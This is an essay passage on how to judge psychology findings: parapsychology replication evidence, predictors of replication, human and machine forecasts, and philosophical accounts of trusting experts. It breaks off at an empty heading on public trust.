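Alexander wrote that parapsychologists find evidence for psychic phenomena about as easily as other scientists find evidence for ordinary ones. Wiseman and Watt have since counted how often parapsychologists find such evidence. In 2012, Caroline Watt and Jim Kennedy set up a registry at the University of Edinburgh where parapsychologists can preregister their studies. The registry's staff review each plan for a confirmatory study, almost always ask for changes, and publish it in a form that researchers cannot later alter or withdraw.

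By November 2025, researchers had posted results for 100 preregistered hypotheses, and 16% were supported. Parapsychologists had tested 204 hypotheses without preregistration in the same journals over the same period, and 46.6% of those were supported. In the earlier scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 8.4% were supported with registration and 28.4% without.

Researchers chose whether to preregister, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Sixteen percent is also more than the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Wiseman and Watt warn that preregistered experiments can still have flaws such as poor randomization, and some registered studies never produced results.

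In a study that Wiseman and Watt cite, which also counted every formal analysis, 66% of ordinary psychology studies and 48% of preregistered ones reported significant effects. Both rates are higher than those for parapsychology, the placebo group in this comparison, and the gap is wider among preregistered studies.

These rates also roughly limit how strongly a single study can support a claim. Suppose that every positive result in parapsychology is false and that other fields produce false positives equally often. Even if true hypotheses always gave positive results, the likelihood ratio of a positive finding would be at most 1 ÷ 0.466, or about 2.1, without preregistration, and 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6.3, with it. A claim that starts with a 10% probability of being true would then rise to at most 19% or 41%, respectively. So even someone who thinks social psychology is no more careful than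 parapsychology has reason to discount its findings heavily, but not to dismiss them.

### The staring experiments

Preregistration can't remove bias introduced while an experiment is running. In a classic parapsychology experiment, a participant sits alone in front of a video camera while someone in another room stares at the participant's image at random moments. The experimenters measure electrical changes in the participant's skin, a sign of arousal, to see whether the person senses the stare. Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in the effect, repeatedly found it, while Richard Wiseman, a skeptic, repeatedly found no effect.

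In the 1990s, Schlitz and Wiseman ran the experiment together in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and procedure. Each greeted and stared at half of the participants. Schlitz found an effect in her sessions and Wiseman found none in his. Alexander thought this was baffling, since neither of them had an ordinary way to tell the participants when the staring was happening, and he wanted other people to repeat the experiment ninety times.

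Schlitz and Wiseman had already repeated it twice. Their second joint study gave the same split, but in the third, which they published with Caroline Watt and Dean Radin in 2006, neither experimenter found an effect. The earlier splits may have been luck, or a flaw may have affected only Schlitz's sessions. Schlitz later tried one of Bem's experiments, and FORRT's *Feeling the future*, a record of attempts to repeat his work, lists her 2021 study with Delorme as a failure, so being a believer was evidently not enough to get the result.

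There is better evidence that experimenters' expectations matter in ordinary science. In an experiment Alexander describes, Robert Rosenthal gave laboratories identical rats but told some that their rats were bred to be clever and others that theirs were bred to be dull. The supposedly clever rats learned better. In studies of psychotherapy, the treatment the researcher favors does better by an average of about 0.54 standard deviations. That is six times Bem's pooled effect, so a much smaller bias of this kind could explain all of his evidence.

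### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to rule out every such explanation at once. They chose Bem's Experiment 1 because it had produced the largest effect of any of his designs in the meta-analysis. A panel that included Bem, made up of 15 researchers who thought his results showed psychic ability and 14 who didn't, revised the study plan until they agreed it was sound. The panel also approved in advance the conclusion Kekecs and colleagues would publish for each possible outcome.

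Ten laboratories in nine countries ran the experiment. The software ran on a central server and sent each guess straight to a public archive, where anyone could watch the data come in and tampering would leave a trace. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before testing anyone, and outside auditors checked the project.

The 2,115 participants guessed correctly on 49.89% of the 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. Kekecs and colleagues had planned for enough guesses to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a true rate of 51%. The result was 72 times as likely if people guess at random as if they can beat chance. Experimenters who believed in psychic powers got no better results than those who did not.

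Kekecs and colleagues say their study can't rule out psychic powers in general, but that this experiment is unlikely to reveal them. Kennedy, who had helped set up the Edinburgh registry, audited the project after publication and found errors, including departures from the protocol. A published correction describes them.

A larger project soon reached the same result. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues ran the experiment online with 26,483 participants, as reported in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025). To check for hidden bias, they also had a random number generator make the guesses in place of people, and its results stayed close to 50%.

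| Study | Guesses | Correct | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 |
| Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 |
| Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 |

Study 1 failed to confirm Bem's prediction, but Walleczek and colleagues noticed that people had done slightly *worse* than chance. They preregistered a test for a difference in either direction for Study 2 and found the same result. If they had stopped there, they could have reported a new psychic effect, perhaps an unconscious avoidance of erotic pictures, backed by a large preregistered replication. But they ran Study 3, and the effect disappeared. They think the earlier result was most likely a false positive.

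Adding the erotic trials from another part of Study 1 and from the Transparent Psi Project gives about 458,000 guesses, nearly 300 times as many as in Bem's original experiment. The guesses were correct 49.9% of the time.

The parapsychologist Thomas Rabeyron, a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, argues in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) that the field's results lead to a paradox that calls into question whether the scientific method suits psychic research. But if experiments can't test psychic powers, positive results aren't evidence for them.

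### Grounds for rejection

The case against precognition depends on both its low prior probability and the risk that similar experiments share a flaw. When a claim is that improbable, even a small chance of a shared flaw outweighs any number of positive results from the same kind of experiment. The same risk would do much less to weaken the evidence for a claim as plausible as the gratitude hypothesis.

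Before the replications under tighter control failed, a reader could only suspect that Bem's positive results came from bias. Bias is now by far the best explanation, because the effect vanished when Kekecs and colleagues removed the opportunities for bias. Mrs Stewart's card guessing was never tested that way, so the case against it rests more heavily on the low prior probability of ESP.

Few other disputed fields are in the same position. Homeopathy comes closest, since many of its remedies are so dilute that they probably contain no molecules of the original ingredient. A positive trial therefore has to outweigh a great deal of evidence from chemistry. Some priming experiments have failed badly under tighter controls, but it would not violate any law of physics for a word to affect how fast someone walks. Those failures justify rejecting particular experiments and distrusting others that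 use the same methods.

Social psychology as a whole gives scientists much less reason for outright rejection than parapsychology does. Most of its claims are plausible before testing, and many hold up when retested. If its findings were false, as those on precognition appear to be, almost none should replicate, but about half of the psychology findings in SCORE did.

Even in parapsychology, scientists can reject the claim that psychic powers exist without rejecting everything the field publishes. Patrizio Tressoldi, another co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, ran one of the laboratories in the Transparent Psi Project, and parapsychologists built the registry in which most preregistered hypotheses failed. Ignoring all research by parapsychologists would mean discarding much of the best evidence against psychic powers.

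## Judging a finding by its field or by its own features

Step 3 of the argument for dismissal is that nothing else known about a finding sets it apart from the rest of its field. Suppose a psychologist surveys 1,500 adults and reports that agreeable people volunteer more often, with a p-value of 0.0002. The finding belongs to psychology, where 49% of papers replicated in SCORE. It also belongs to personality research, to large surveys and to results with very small p-values, each with its own replication rate. Someone who knows only that the finding comes from psychology has to use the psychology rate, but anyone who has read the abstract also knows that it belongs to these other groups.

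### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the choice among these groups the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes rarely have them. The class "large surveys linking agreeableness to volunteering, with p below 0.001" describes the invented finding much better than "psychology" does, but it probably contains too few replication attempts to estimate a success rate.

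Even moderately narrow classes of findings can have too few replication attempts for a precise estimate of their replication rate. In the 2015 psychology project, 11 of the original studies had p-values above 0.04, and only 2 replicated. That is a rate of 18%, but with 11 studies the true rate could be from about 5% to 48%.

Critics and defenders of a finding can each group it with whichever class of studies has the replication record that suits their case. If the same studies are grouped in enough ways, some groups will have extreme replication rates by chance, just as some analyses of a dataset will be significant by chance. A class is easier to defend if there was a reason to choose it before anyone knew its replication rate.

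### Personality psychology

*How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (Soto, 2019) reports attempts to replicate 78 published links between the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and how people's lives turn out. The replications were preregistered and had a median of 1,504 participants. In 87% of them, the link was significant in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies.

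Part of this success comes from the large samples, compared with a median of 545 participants in SCORE's replications. But sample size doesn't explain why Soto's effects shrank by only about a quarter, while the median effect in SCORE fell by more than half. A reader who applied psychology's overall replication rate to one of these 78 findings would have badly underestimated its chance of replicating.

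The Association for Psychological Science reports some limits of the project in *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*. Soto used online surveys in which people described themselves at a single point in time, whereas some of the original researchers had followed people for years or interviewed them in person. The replication effects tended to be larger when the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report, which could mean that both studies shared the same error. For example, people who like to make a good impression may exaggerate both how agreeable they are and how much they volunteer, in which case every survey of this kind would find a link between the two. The 87% replication rate shows that the correlations are repeatable, but it doesn't show what causes them.

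### Which features predict replication

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* found that an original study's p-value was among the best predictors of whether it would replicate. Of the original studies with p below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 26% of those with p between 0.02 and 0.04.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in 103 findings pooled from four replication projects, although 40 of them came from the 2015 project. About 74% of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest.

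The type of claim also affects how likely a finding is to replicate. "Gratitude makes people more generous" describes a simple effect, while "Gratitude makes religious people more generous, but not other people" describes an *interaction*, where the size of one effect depends on something else. Interactions are hard to detect. If half the participants are religious, finding a difference between the two groups' effects takes about four times as many participants as finding an overall effect of the same size. In the 2015 project, 47% of simple effects replicated but only 22% of interactions did.

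| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines in SCORE | Education, 63.1% | Economics, 42.5% |
| Areas of psychology, 2015 project | Cognitive, 50% | Social, 25% |
| Type of claim, 2015 project | Simple effect, 47% | Interaction, 22% |
| p-value, 2015 project | Below 0.001, 63% | Above 0.04, 18% |
| p-value, four projects | 0.005 or less, 74% | Above 0.005, 28% |

The gap in the top row is between the best and worst of six disciplines, and chance could easily have produced it. The gap in the bottom row is more than twice as wide. It comes from splitting 103 findings at a threshold other researchers had already proposed, and chance would produce a gap that size less than one time in 1,000.

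Other features were weaker guides in the 2015 project. Original studies with larger effects replicated more often (a correlation of 0.30), though their effects also tended to shrink more. Surprising findings replicated less often (−0.24), as expected if surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true. The experience and expertise of the original team were almost unrelated to replication (−0.07).

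Surprisingly, original studies with more participants did slightly worse (−0.15), probably because the project combined different designs. Its social psychology studies typically had about 75 participants, while its cognitive studies had fewer than 40 but often measured each person many times. The cognitive studies replicated twice as often. A larger sample is still better for the same design, but a reader can't compare a memory experiment with a survey by counting participants.

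### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports that gratitude makes religious people more generous but has no effect on others, with p = 0.0004. The tiny p-value suggests that the finding will replicate, though its being an interaction counts against that. A reader can combine both features with the field's replication record using likelihood ratios, which compare how common each feature is among findings that replicated with how common it is among those that failed.

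In the 2015 project, 35 of the 97 positive findings replicated. P-values below 0.001 were about three times as common among the findings that replicated (20 of 35, or 57%) as among those that failed (12 of 62, or 19%). Of the findings classified by type, interactions were about half as common among those that replicated (8 of 31, or 26%) as among those that failed (29 of 55, or 53%).

SCORE's overall rate of 49% corresponds to odds of 0.96.

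| What the reader knows | Odds of replicating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the field | 0.96 | 49% |
| p is below 0.001 | 2.8 | 74% |
| It is an interaction | 0.47 | 32% |
| Both | 1.4 | 58% |

Either feature alone would change the estimate a lot, but together they mostly cancel out, leaving it only nine points above the field's rate.

The 58% estimate holds only if the two features provide separate information, and they may not. Interactions probably fail to replicate partly because their p-values are usually weak. If so, being an interaction should lower the estimate less when the p-value is strong, and the estimate should be closer to 74%. The ratios are also rough because they come from so few studies. The ratio for p-values below 0.001 could be from about 1.7 to 5.3, which would put the estimate from that feature alone between 61% and 84%.

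### Human forecasts

Experts can weigh many features at once, including some that are hard to measure, such as whether the experiment sounds contrived. In SCORE, two teams collected such judgments on 3,000 papers.

The repliCATS project used small-group discussion. According to its *Resources for repliCATS participants*, each person first reads the paper alone and estimates the chance of replication, with a lower and an upper bound. Group members then see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, discuss them online, and can revise their own estimates. The project combines the final estimates mathematically.

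Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy (one of Bird's critics), used surveys and prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks a finding has a 60% chance of replicating will buy at a price of 0.40, which pushes the price up. The final price is the group's estimate of that probability.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS against 37 replications. By the best measure for each, Replication Markets was right 76% of the time and repliCATS 78%. Picking the best measure after seeing the results makes the forecasts look more accurate, and the median figures were 73% and 68%. With only 37 replications, an observed accuracy of 76% is compatible with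 a true accuracy between about 60% and 87%.

Forecasters' accuracy has to be judged against the rate of replication. If 90% of findings replicated, someone who always predicted success would be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual studies. When about half replicate, that strategy is right only about half the time, so the forecasters' 76% accuracy is about halfway between uninformed guessing and perfect prediction. If they are equally good at spotting successes and failures, a prediction of success has a likelihood ratio of 76 ÷ 24, or about 3, roughly the same ratio as for a p-value below 0.001.

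Perfect forecasts may also be impossible. If SCORE's replications had only 65% power, someone who knew exactly which findings were true would still predict only about 73% of the outcomes correctly, because the rest would depend on chance. With nearly perfect power, that person's forecasts would be almost perfect. Some forecasts counted as errors may therefore have been right about the finding when the replication was wrong.

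Prediction markets are better at identifying failures than successes. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, traders expected 31 findings to fail, and 28 did. They expected the other 72 to replicate, but only about 66% did. The overall replication rate was 49%, so a prediction of failure lowered a finding's chance of replicating, to about 10%, by more than a prediction of success raised it. Low power in some of the replications may explain part of this difference.

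These markets were right about 75 of the 103 findings, or 73%. Anyone who predicted success when p was 0.005 or less, and failure otherwise, would also have gotten 75 right, according to figures from Gordon and colleagues. The market prices contained more information than this rule because they distinguished strong expectations from weak ones. But a reader with no expertise could have made equally good yes-or-no predictions from the paper's p-value alone.

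People without a PhD in psychology can also predict better than chance which findings will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, described 27 prominent findings to 233 such people. Their predictions were 59% accurate when they saw only a description of the study and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Their accuracy from descriptions alone suggests that a finding's plausibility is a useful clue, even when judged by people who know little about the research.

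Experience may not help much either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (Marcoci et al., 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced forecasters.

In a newer study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Prices were more weakly correlated with the outcomes than in the earlier pooled data (0.43 compared with 0.58). The researchers concluded that forecasts can complement replications but that running a replication is much more informative.

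### Machine forecasts

SCORE also paid three teams to automate the assessment of replicability. One system filled a prediction market with trading bots, and the others analyzed features such as the structure of a paper's argument. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report that the systems partly reproduced the spread of human judgments but could not tell findings that replicated from those that didn't.

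Those systems predate current language models. In 2025, the Center for Open Science began a public competition to forecast whether findings would replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* reports that teams could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method. The competition used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it fails, while always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

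| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | about 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in Round 1 to 63% in Round 2. By Round 2, the best models had either matched or beaten earlier attempts, depending on the comparison, at predicting whether the same claims would replicate.

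Round 3, whose results the Center published in August 2026, used claims about health behavior from outside SCORE. The models still tended to give higher probabilities to the claims that replicated, but their probabilities were too high overall. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center suggests that the teams had grown used to the replication rates of 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, while only 46% of the new claims replicated. The Center also warns against concluding much from 41 claims.

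Language models are already useful for checking published calculations. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran one on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues compared analyses by language models with the original findings of 180 studies, and concluded that the models could support audits but not replace expert judgment (*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, 2026). Checks like these make it easier to learn how a finding differs from others in its field, but they test reproducibility, which is only weakly related to replication.

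### How weakly the signs agree

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) combined the results of SCORE's different checks. The correlations among replicability, reproducibility and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, though one of them is unreliable because the researchers chose papers for robustness testing partly by whether they were reproducible. Education had the highest replication rate of any discipline and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%).

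Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication (range −0.10 to 0.47). For other possible signs of credibility, the median absolute correlation with the three checks was 0.08. If half of all findings replicate and half have a certain feature, a correlation of 0.23 means that the feature predicts the outcome correctly about 62% of the time. A correlation of 0.08 means that it does so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

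These results count against using a simple checklist, because five features that each look reassuring may add little to one another, and some may be unrelated to replication. They are also a reason for caution about the worked example, whose ratios of 3 and 0.5 come from 100 psychology studies and may be weaker elsewhere. But a feature that correlates weakly with replication can still be useful, since the feature may be badly measured and a single replication is a noisy measure of whether a claim is true.

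### When the field still matters

Someone who has seen only a headline can judge the finding by little except its field. Step 3 is no longer true once the reader looks up the p-value and the type of claim, which usually takes a few minutes.

A field's record is still useful after that, because it helps correct for optimism. Prices in the markets that Gordon and colleagues studied implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. Multiplying a forecaster's odds by about 0.57 corrects for this gap and turns a 70% forecast into 57%. In the later markets run by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the average forecast was 70% and the actual rate was 57%. The match is partly luck, but researchers evidently overestimate how often their colleagues' findings will replicate. The Round 3 models' forecasts were also too high when the models were applied to claims with a lower replication rate.

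A finding's field can also provide information that the paper leaves out. A p-value of 0.001 means less if researchers in that field routinely try dozens of analyses and report one. So far there is little evidence that this makes p-values much less useful in some fields than in others. Gordon and colleagues found no evidence that the relationship between p-values and replication differed across the four projects, which covered psychology, experimental economics and social science more broadly. However, four projects are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

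A field's name is sometimes mostly a proxy for features that a reader could check directly. "Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science" (2015) attributed part of the gap in replication rates between cognitive and social psychology to weaker original effects in social psychology. Readers should therefore discount a social psychology experiment with a strong effect and many measurements per person much less than the field's 25% replication rate suggests.

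Once a finding has been successfully replicated in a good study, its field says little more about whether it is true. Suppose a reader gives a claim from cognitive psychology a 50% chance of being true and one from social psychology 25%, and both then succeed in honest replications with 95% power. Such a success is 38 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (95% ÷ 2.5%), so the probabilities rise to 97% and 93%. The gap between them shrinks from 25 points to less than 5. It would stay wider if the reader suspected that social psychologists' methods share a flaw.

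## How an outsider can judge whether a field deserves trust

Most people who hear about a psychology finding never look up the study's p-value, though it would take only a few minutes. Whether they believe the finding depends largely on what they think of psychologists.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that much of what people know depends on trusting others. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If anyone knows the result of such a paper, then people can know things without having the evidence themselves. Hardwig concluded that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking a question through alone. But his argument doesn't show which experts deserve this trust, and having doctorates and journals isn't enough, since parapsychologists have them too.

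### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other people qualified to judge think of their expertise, including their degrees
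- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts in social psychology may all have learned the same methods from the same teachers, and so they may all make the same mistakes. This is a problem for someone deciding whether to trust the field as a whole.

Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers would repeat what the guru says whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no support for it. Shared training can have a milder effect of the same kind. If all psychologists learn a method with the same flaw, that flaw limits how much support their agreement can add.

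Credentials have a similar weakness. They help an outsider tell a competent member of a field from an impostor, but they do not show whether the field itself is sound. A doctorate in social psychology shows that other social psychologists think its holder has mastered their methods, and a doctorate in astrology would likewise show that other astrologers think its holder has mastered theirs.

A novice who can't follow a debate may still notice which side answers objections and which avoids them. Comparing their answers doesn't help if both sides share a mistaken assumption, because neither will bring it up. It works better when the critics trained in another field, as when physicists dispute precognition. If all psychologists need positive results to get published, a novice has reason to discount what they report, even though this doesn't help in choosing between two of them.

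Track records are the best evidence about a whole field. In Goldman's example, people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens, and astronomers' shared training can't affect whether it does. Few findings in social psychology have such visible consequences, so the closest thing to a track record is the replication rate. Psychologists produced much of that evidence themselves, but their shared training did not stop them from reporting that about half of their colleagues' findings failed to replicate.

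### Vladimir_M's two tests

*Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream* (2011), a post by Vladimir_M on the forum LessWrong, offers two tests that require no knowledge of individual studies.

The low-hanging fruit test is whether a field still has problems that are both interesting and feasible. If it does, capable people can build careers on honest work. Once such problems run out, researchers are unlikely to admit it and find other jobs. Vladimir_M expects them to keep publishing work that looks scientific but has less and less to do with reality.

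The vested-interest test is whether ideology or money has a stake in the answers. Vladimir_M thinks failing this test is much worse. In his view, researchers who have merely run out of good problems exaggerate work that is still basically sound, while those in ideologically charged fields can drift into "outright delusion". He applied the tests to several fields:

| Field | Feasible problems left? | Ideology or money at stake? | Vladimir_M's verdict |
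|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral genetics | Yes | Yes | Much nonsense in prestigious journals |
| Macroeconomics | No | Yes | Imitation of science |
| Nutrition | No | A little | Mostly nonsense, perhaps with a few solid findings |
| Climate science | Unsure | Yes | Don't dismiss contrarians out of hand |

He argues that macroeconomists have no sound method for answering their main questions, and that almost any answer they give favors one political side. He points to theories that can predict anything and to eminent economists who treat one another as cranks. A microeconomist who commented on the post shared some of these concerns but blamed a lack of data, since nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole country. That explanation also justifies low confidence in macroeconomists' claims, without assuming they are pretending.

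Vladimir_M's view of nutrition is hard to reconcile with his own theory. He says that fields which fail only the low-hanging fruit test are still fundamentally sound, yet he thinks nutrition research is mostly nonsense even though ideology has little influence on it. Nutrition researchers have plenty of interesting questions left, but people who eat differently also differ in many other ways, so weak studies are far easier to run than good ones. How easily researchers can publish results without a sound method may therefore be a better test of a field than how many problems they have left.

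One commenter objected that a shortage of feasible problems is a reason to expect less progress from a field, but not to doubt its existing claims. A field may even have run out of easy problems because it solved them. Vladimir_M mentions historical linguistics as an exception to his test. Historical linguists cannot reliably date the oldest branches of language families, but they reject the unsound methods that other researchers use to date them.

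Vladimir_M complained that climate researchers link climate change to every kind of harm and almost never to any benefit, which he took as a sign of bias. Commenters replied that people have built cities and planted crops to suit the present climate, so most changes would do harm whatever the researchers' politics. Another commenter, a former skeptic who knew some physics, looked into four contrarian arguments, including one about the temperature record, and concluded that mainstream researchers were right about all four. Vladimir_M admitted that he should have supported his claim better, but still thought that many researchers work climate change into weak papers because it is fashionable. Even if he is right, those papers have little bearing on the physics of warming. Fossil fuel companies also have a stake in the answer, so the vested-interest test gives readers as much reason to distrust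 contrarians as to distrust the mainstream.

A reader's own politics can also determine the result of this test. One commenter warned that people who see ideology in a field may be projecting their own, and may use the accusation against any conclusion they dislike. The commenter cited Conservapedia, a conservative online encyclopedia whose founder claimed that liberals promote relativity because it encourages relativism. Less extreme cases are harder to recognize. A reader on the left may see ideology in economics but not in sociology, while a reader on the right may see the reverse. Each will think the test has confirmed their suspicion.

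Vladimir_M couldn't think of any ideologically charged field with reliably sound scholarship. Commenters suggested research on vaccines, AIDS and evolution as counterexamples. He based both tests on his own reading, and there is little systematic evidence for them. If ideology did as much damage as he believes, findings in sociology and political science should replicate worse than those in business research. In SCORE they replicated slightly better, though the samples were too small to settle the question.

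### Relying on scientists without trusting them

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) rejects Hardwig's starting point that science needs to rest on trust. He argues that scientists who find their trust in colleagues unjustified should give it up and rely on them instead.

In Machery's terms, to *trust* scientists is to believe and act on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they report. To *rely* on them is to assume only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. He illustrates the difference with Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in baseball history, who got a hit in less than 37% of his at-bats. Any manager would have put Cobb in the lineup, but none should have assumed he would get a hit. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow an unsure stranger's directions but will ask again on meeting someone else.

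People who trust a report believe it unless they have a reason not to, whereas people who rely on it think it might be true and may act on it while looking for confirmation. According to Machery, reliance is justified if it rests on real signs of competence and good intentions, much as a manager should choose players by their statistics rather than their horoscopes.

Machery writes only about trust among scientists, but reliance is also a sensible attitude for a reader who knows that half of a field's findings fail to replicate. Such a reader discounts a finding without dismissing it. Saying "it might be true" doesn't show how large the discount should be, however, because a reader could say that of a claim with a 5% chance of being true or one with an 80% chance.

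Relying on others also takes work. A patient can't run a second drug trial the way the hiker can simply ask a second stranger. Spending ten minutes checking each of ten findings a week would take about 87 hours a year. Contessa (2021), in *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, calls this the problem of overburdening citizens. Ordinary people have to tell real experts from quacks and decide whom to believe when the real experts disagree. Contessa argues that most proposals for helping them require more time and effort than people can or will give.

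Outsiders can reduce the burden by trusting whatever the relevant scientists agree on. Contessa associates this approach with the historian Naomi Oreskes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. It works for established questions such as whether vaccines are safe, but a new finding about gratitude has no consensus behind it yet. Contessa thinks even this is too much to expect of individuals, and would rather improve the institutions through which scientific knowledge reaches people.

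This objection doesn't refute Machery, since scientists can check their collaborators more easily than the public can. But it means people need a default attitude toward most findings and should check only those where a mistake would do serious harm. For a single new result in psychology, the replication record supports reliance as the default better than it supports trust or dismissal.

### Distrust of competence and distrust of motives

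Relying on scientists involves assuming that they are both able and trying to get things right, and a reader can doubt either. Desmond's *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts* examines people who doubt that experts have their interests at heart, no matter how much competence the experts show.

One of Desmond's cases concerns the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for a study of diabetes. Without asking again, the researchers used the data to study schizophrenia and shared it with other institutions studying the history of Native American migrations. The Havasupai sued the university. Desmond allows that the researchers may have meant well. But many members of Native American tribes see themselves as custodians of the DNA they inherited from their ancestors, and neither the researchers nor the American courts gave this concern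 much weight.

Desmond sets out the reasoning behind this kind of distrust roughly as follows:

1. If a low-status person and a high-status expert come into conflict, other people will tend to support the expert.
2. The low-status person has reason to believe that experts' idea of serving the public leaves out that person's core interests.
3. So the person has reason to expect the expert's future decisions to conflict with those interests.
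4. The person also has reason to expect little support from others when that happens.
5. So the person has reason to distrust the expert because of the expert's high status.

Desmond argues that this reasoning is valid but largely leaves open when its premises are true. The crucial premise is step 2. The Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave some Black communities strong reasons to accept it.

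The conclusion is about whether to put oneself in an expert's hands, for example by giving blood or accepting a treatment. It doesn't imply that what the expert publishes is false. A Havasupai member could refuse to give more blood and still believe the university's findings about diabetes. Desmond himself notes that scientists who care only about status may still publish true claims if their careers depend on being right.

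Wanting a particular answer affects the value of a researcher's findings, but differently from incompetence. Suppose a safety study has an 80% chance of finding harm if a drug is harmful and a 5% chance if it is safe. In a careless laboratory, half of the results are no better than coin tosses. In another laboratory, competent researchers with a stake in the drug take three-quarters of the results that show harm and report them as showing safety. The table gives the likelihood ratio of each laboratory's reports of harm and of safety, in favor of what the report concludes.

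| Laboratory | Report that the drug is harmful | Report that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 16 | 4.8 |
| Careless | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Has a stake in the drug | 16 | 1.2 |

Carelessness makes a laboratory's reports less convincing, whether they find a drug safe or harmful. If the laboratory has a stake in the drug, its report of safety is almost worthless, but its report of harm is as convincing as an honest laboratory's, because the researchers had no reason to invent it.

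Readers who distrust social psychologists because of the psychologists' politics therefore have reason to discount findings that suit those politics. That distrust gives them no reason to discount findings that go against those politics, or findings on neutral subjects such as memory for faces. The desire to publish positive results, however, affects positive findings on every subject. Researchers' priorities can also leave gaps in the evidence. If a trial never measured a side effect that worries a particular group, people in that group can accept every published number and still not know whether the treatment is safe for them.

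Social scientists seem to face both kinds of distrust. In *What's next for the psychology of science rejection?* (2025), Rutjens, van der Lee and Sutton report that people see behavioral scientists as less competent than natural scientists. In a Dutch survey they cite, people trusted research on discrimination and inequality less than research on any other topic it covered. The researchers suggest that some employees may dislike such research because they fear that policies based on it would hurt their promotion chances. They also warn that survey respondents asked about "science" may be thinking mainly of natural science, so high trust in science overall doesn't show that people trust psychology.

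### Reasonable deference to the wrong sources

People often distrust a field because someone they trust has told them to. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that those who reject climate science or vaccines mostly reason the same way as those who accept them. Both groups defer to sources that seem trustworthy, but the rejecters' sources are unreliable. He compares the rejecters to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it.

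Much of Levy's argument depends on *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. People give more weight to sources that appear to be experts, to claims that several sources repeat, and to speakers who share their values, and Levy considers this rational. He once attributed such beliefs to failures of reasoning, but changed his mind while writing the book. He now favors improving the information people encounter, for instance by making it harder for non-experts to look like experts.

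On this view, someone who dismisses social psychology because a well-read friend calls it worthless may be reasoning well from poor evidence. That is a good reason not to call the person stupid, but it doesn't make the dismissal correct. It also excuses only people who, like the tourist, had no reason to suspect their source, which rules out someone who has heard that the source makes money selling an alternative to vaccines.

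Shared values are a particularly weak guide because they may indicate that a speaker means well, but are poor evidence that the speaker knows anything about the subject. If people on opposite sides of politics each follow the seemingly reasonable rule of deferring to those who share their values, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same field.

### How failed replications affect public trust

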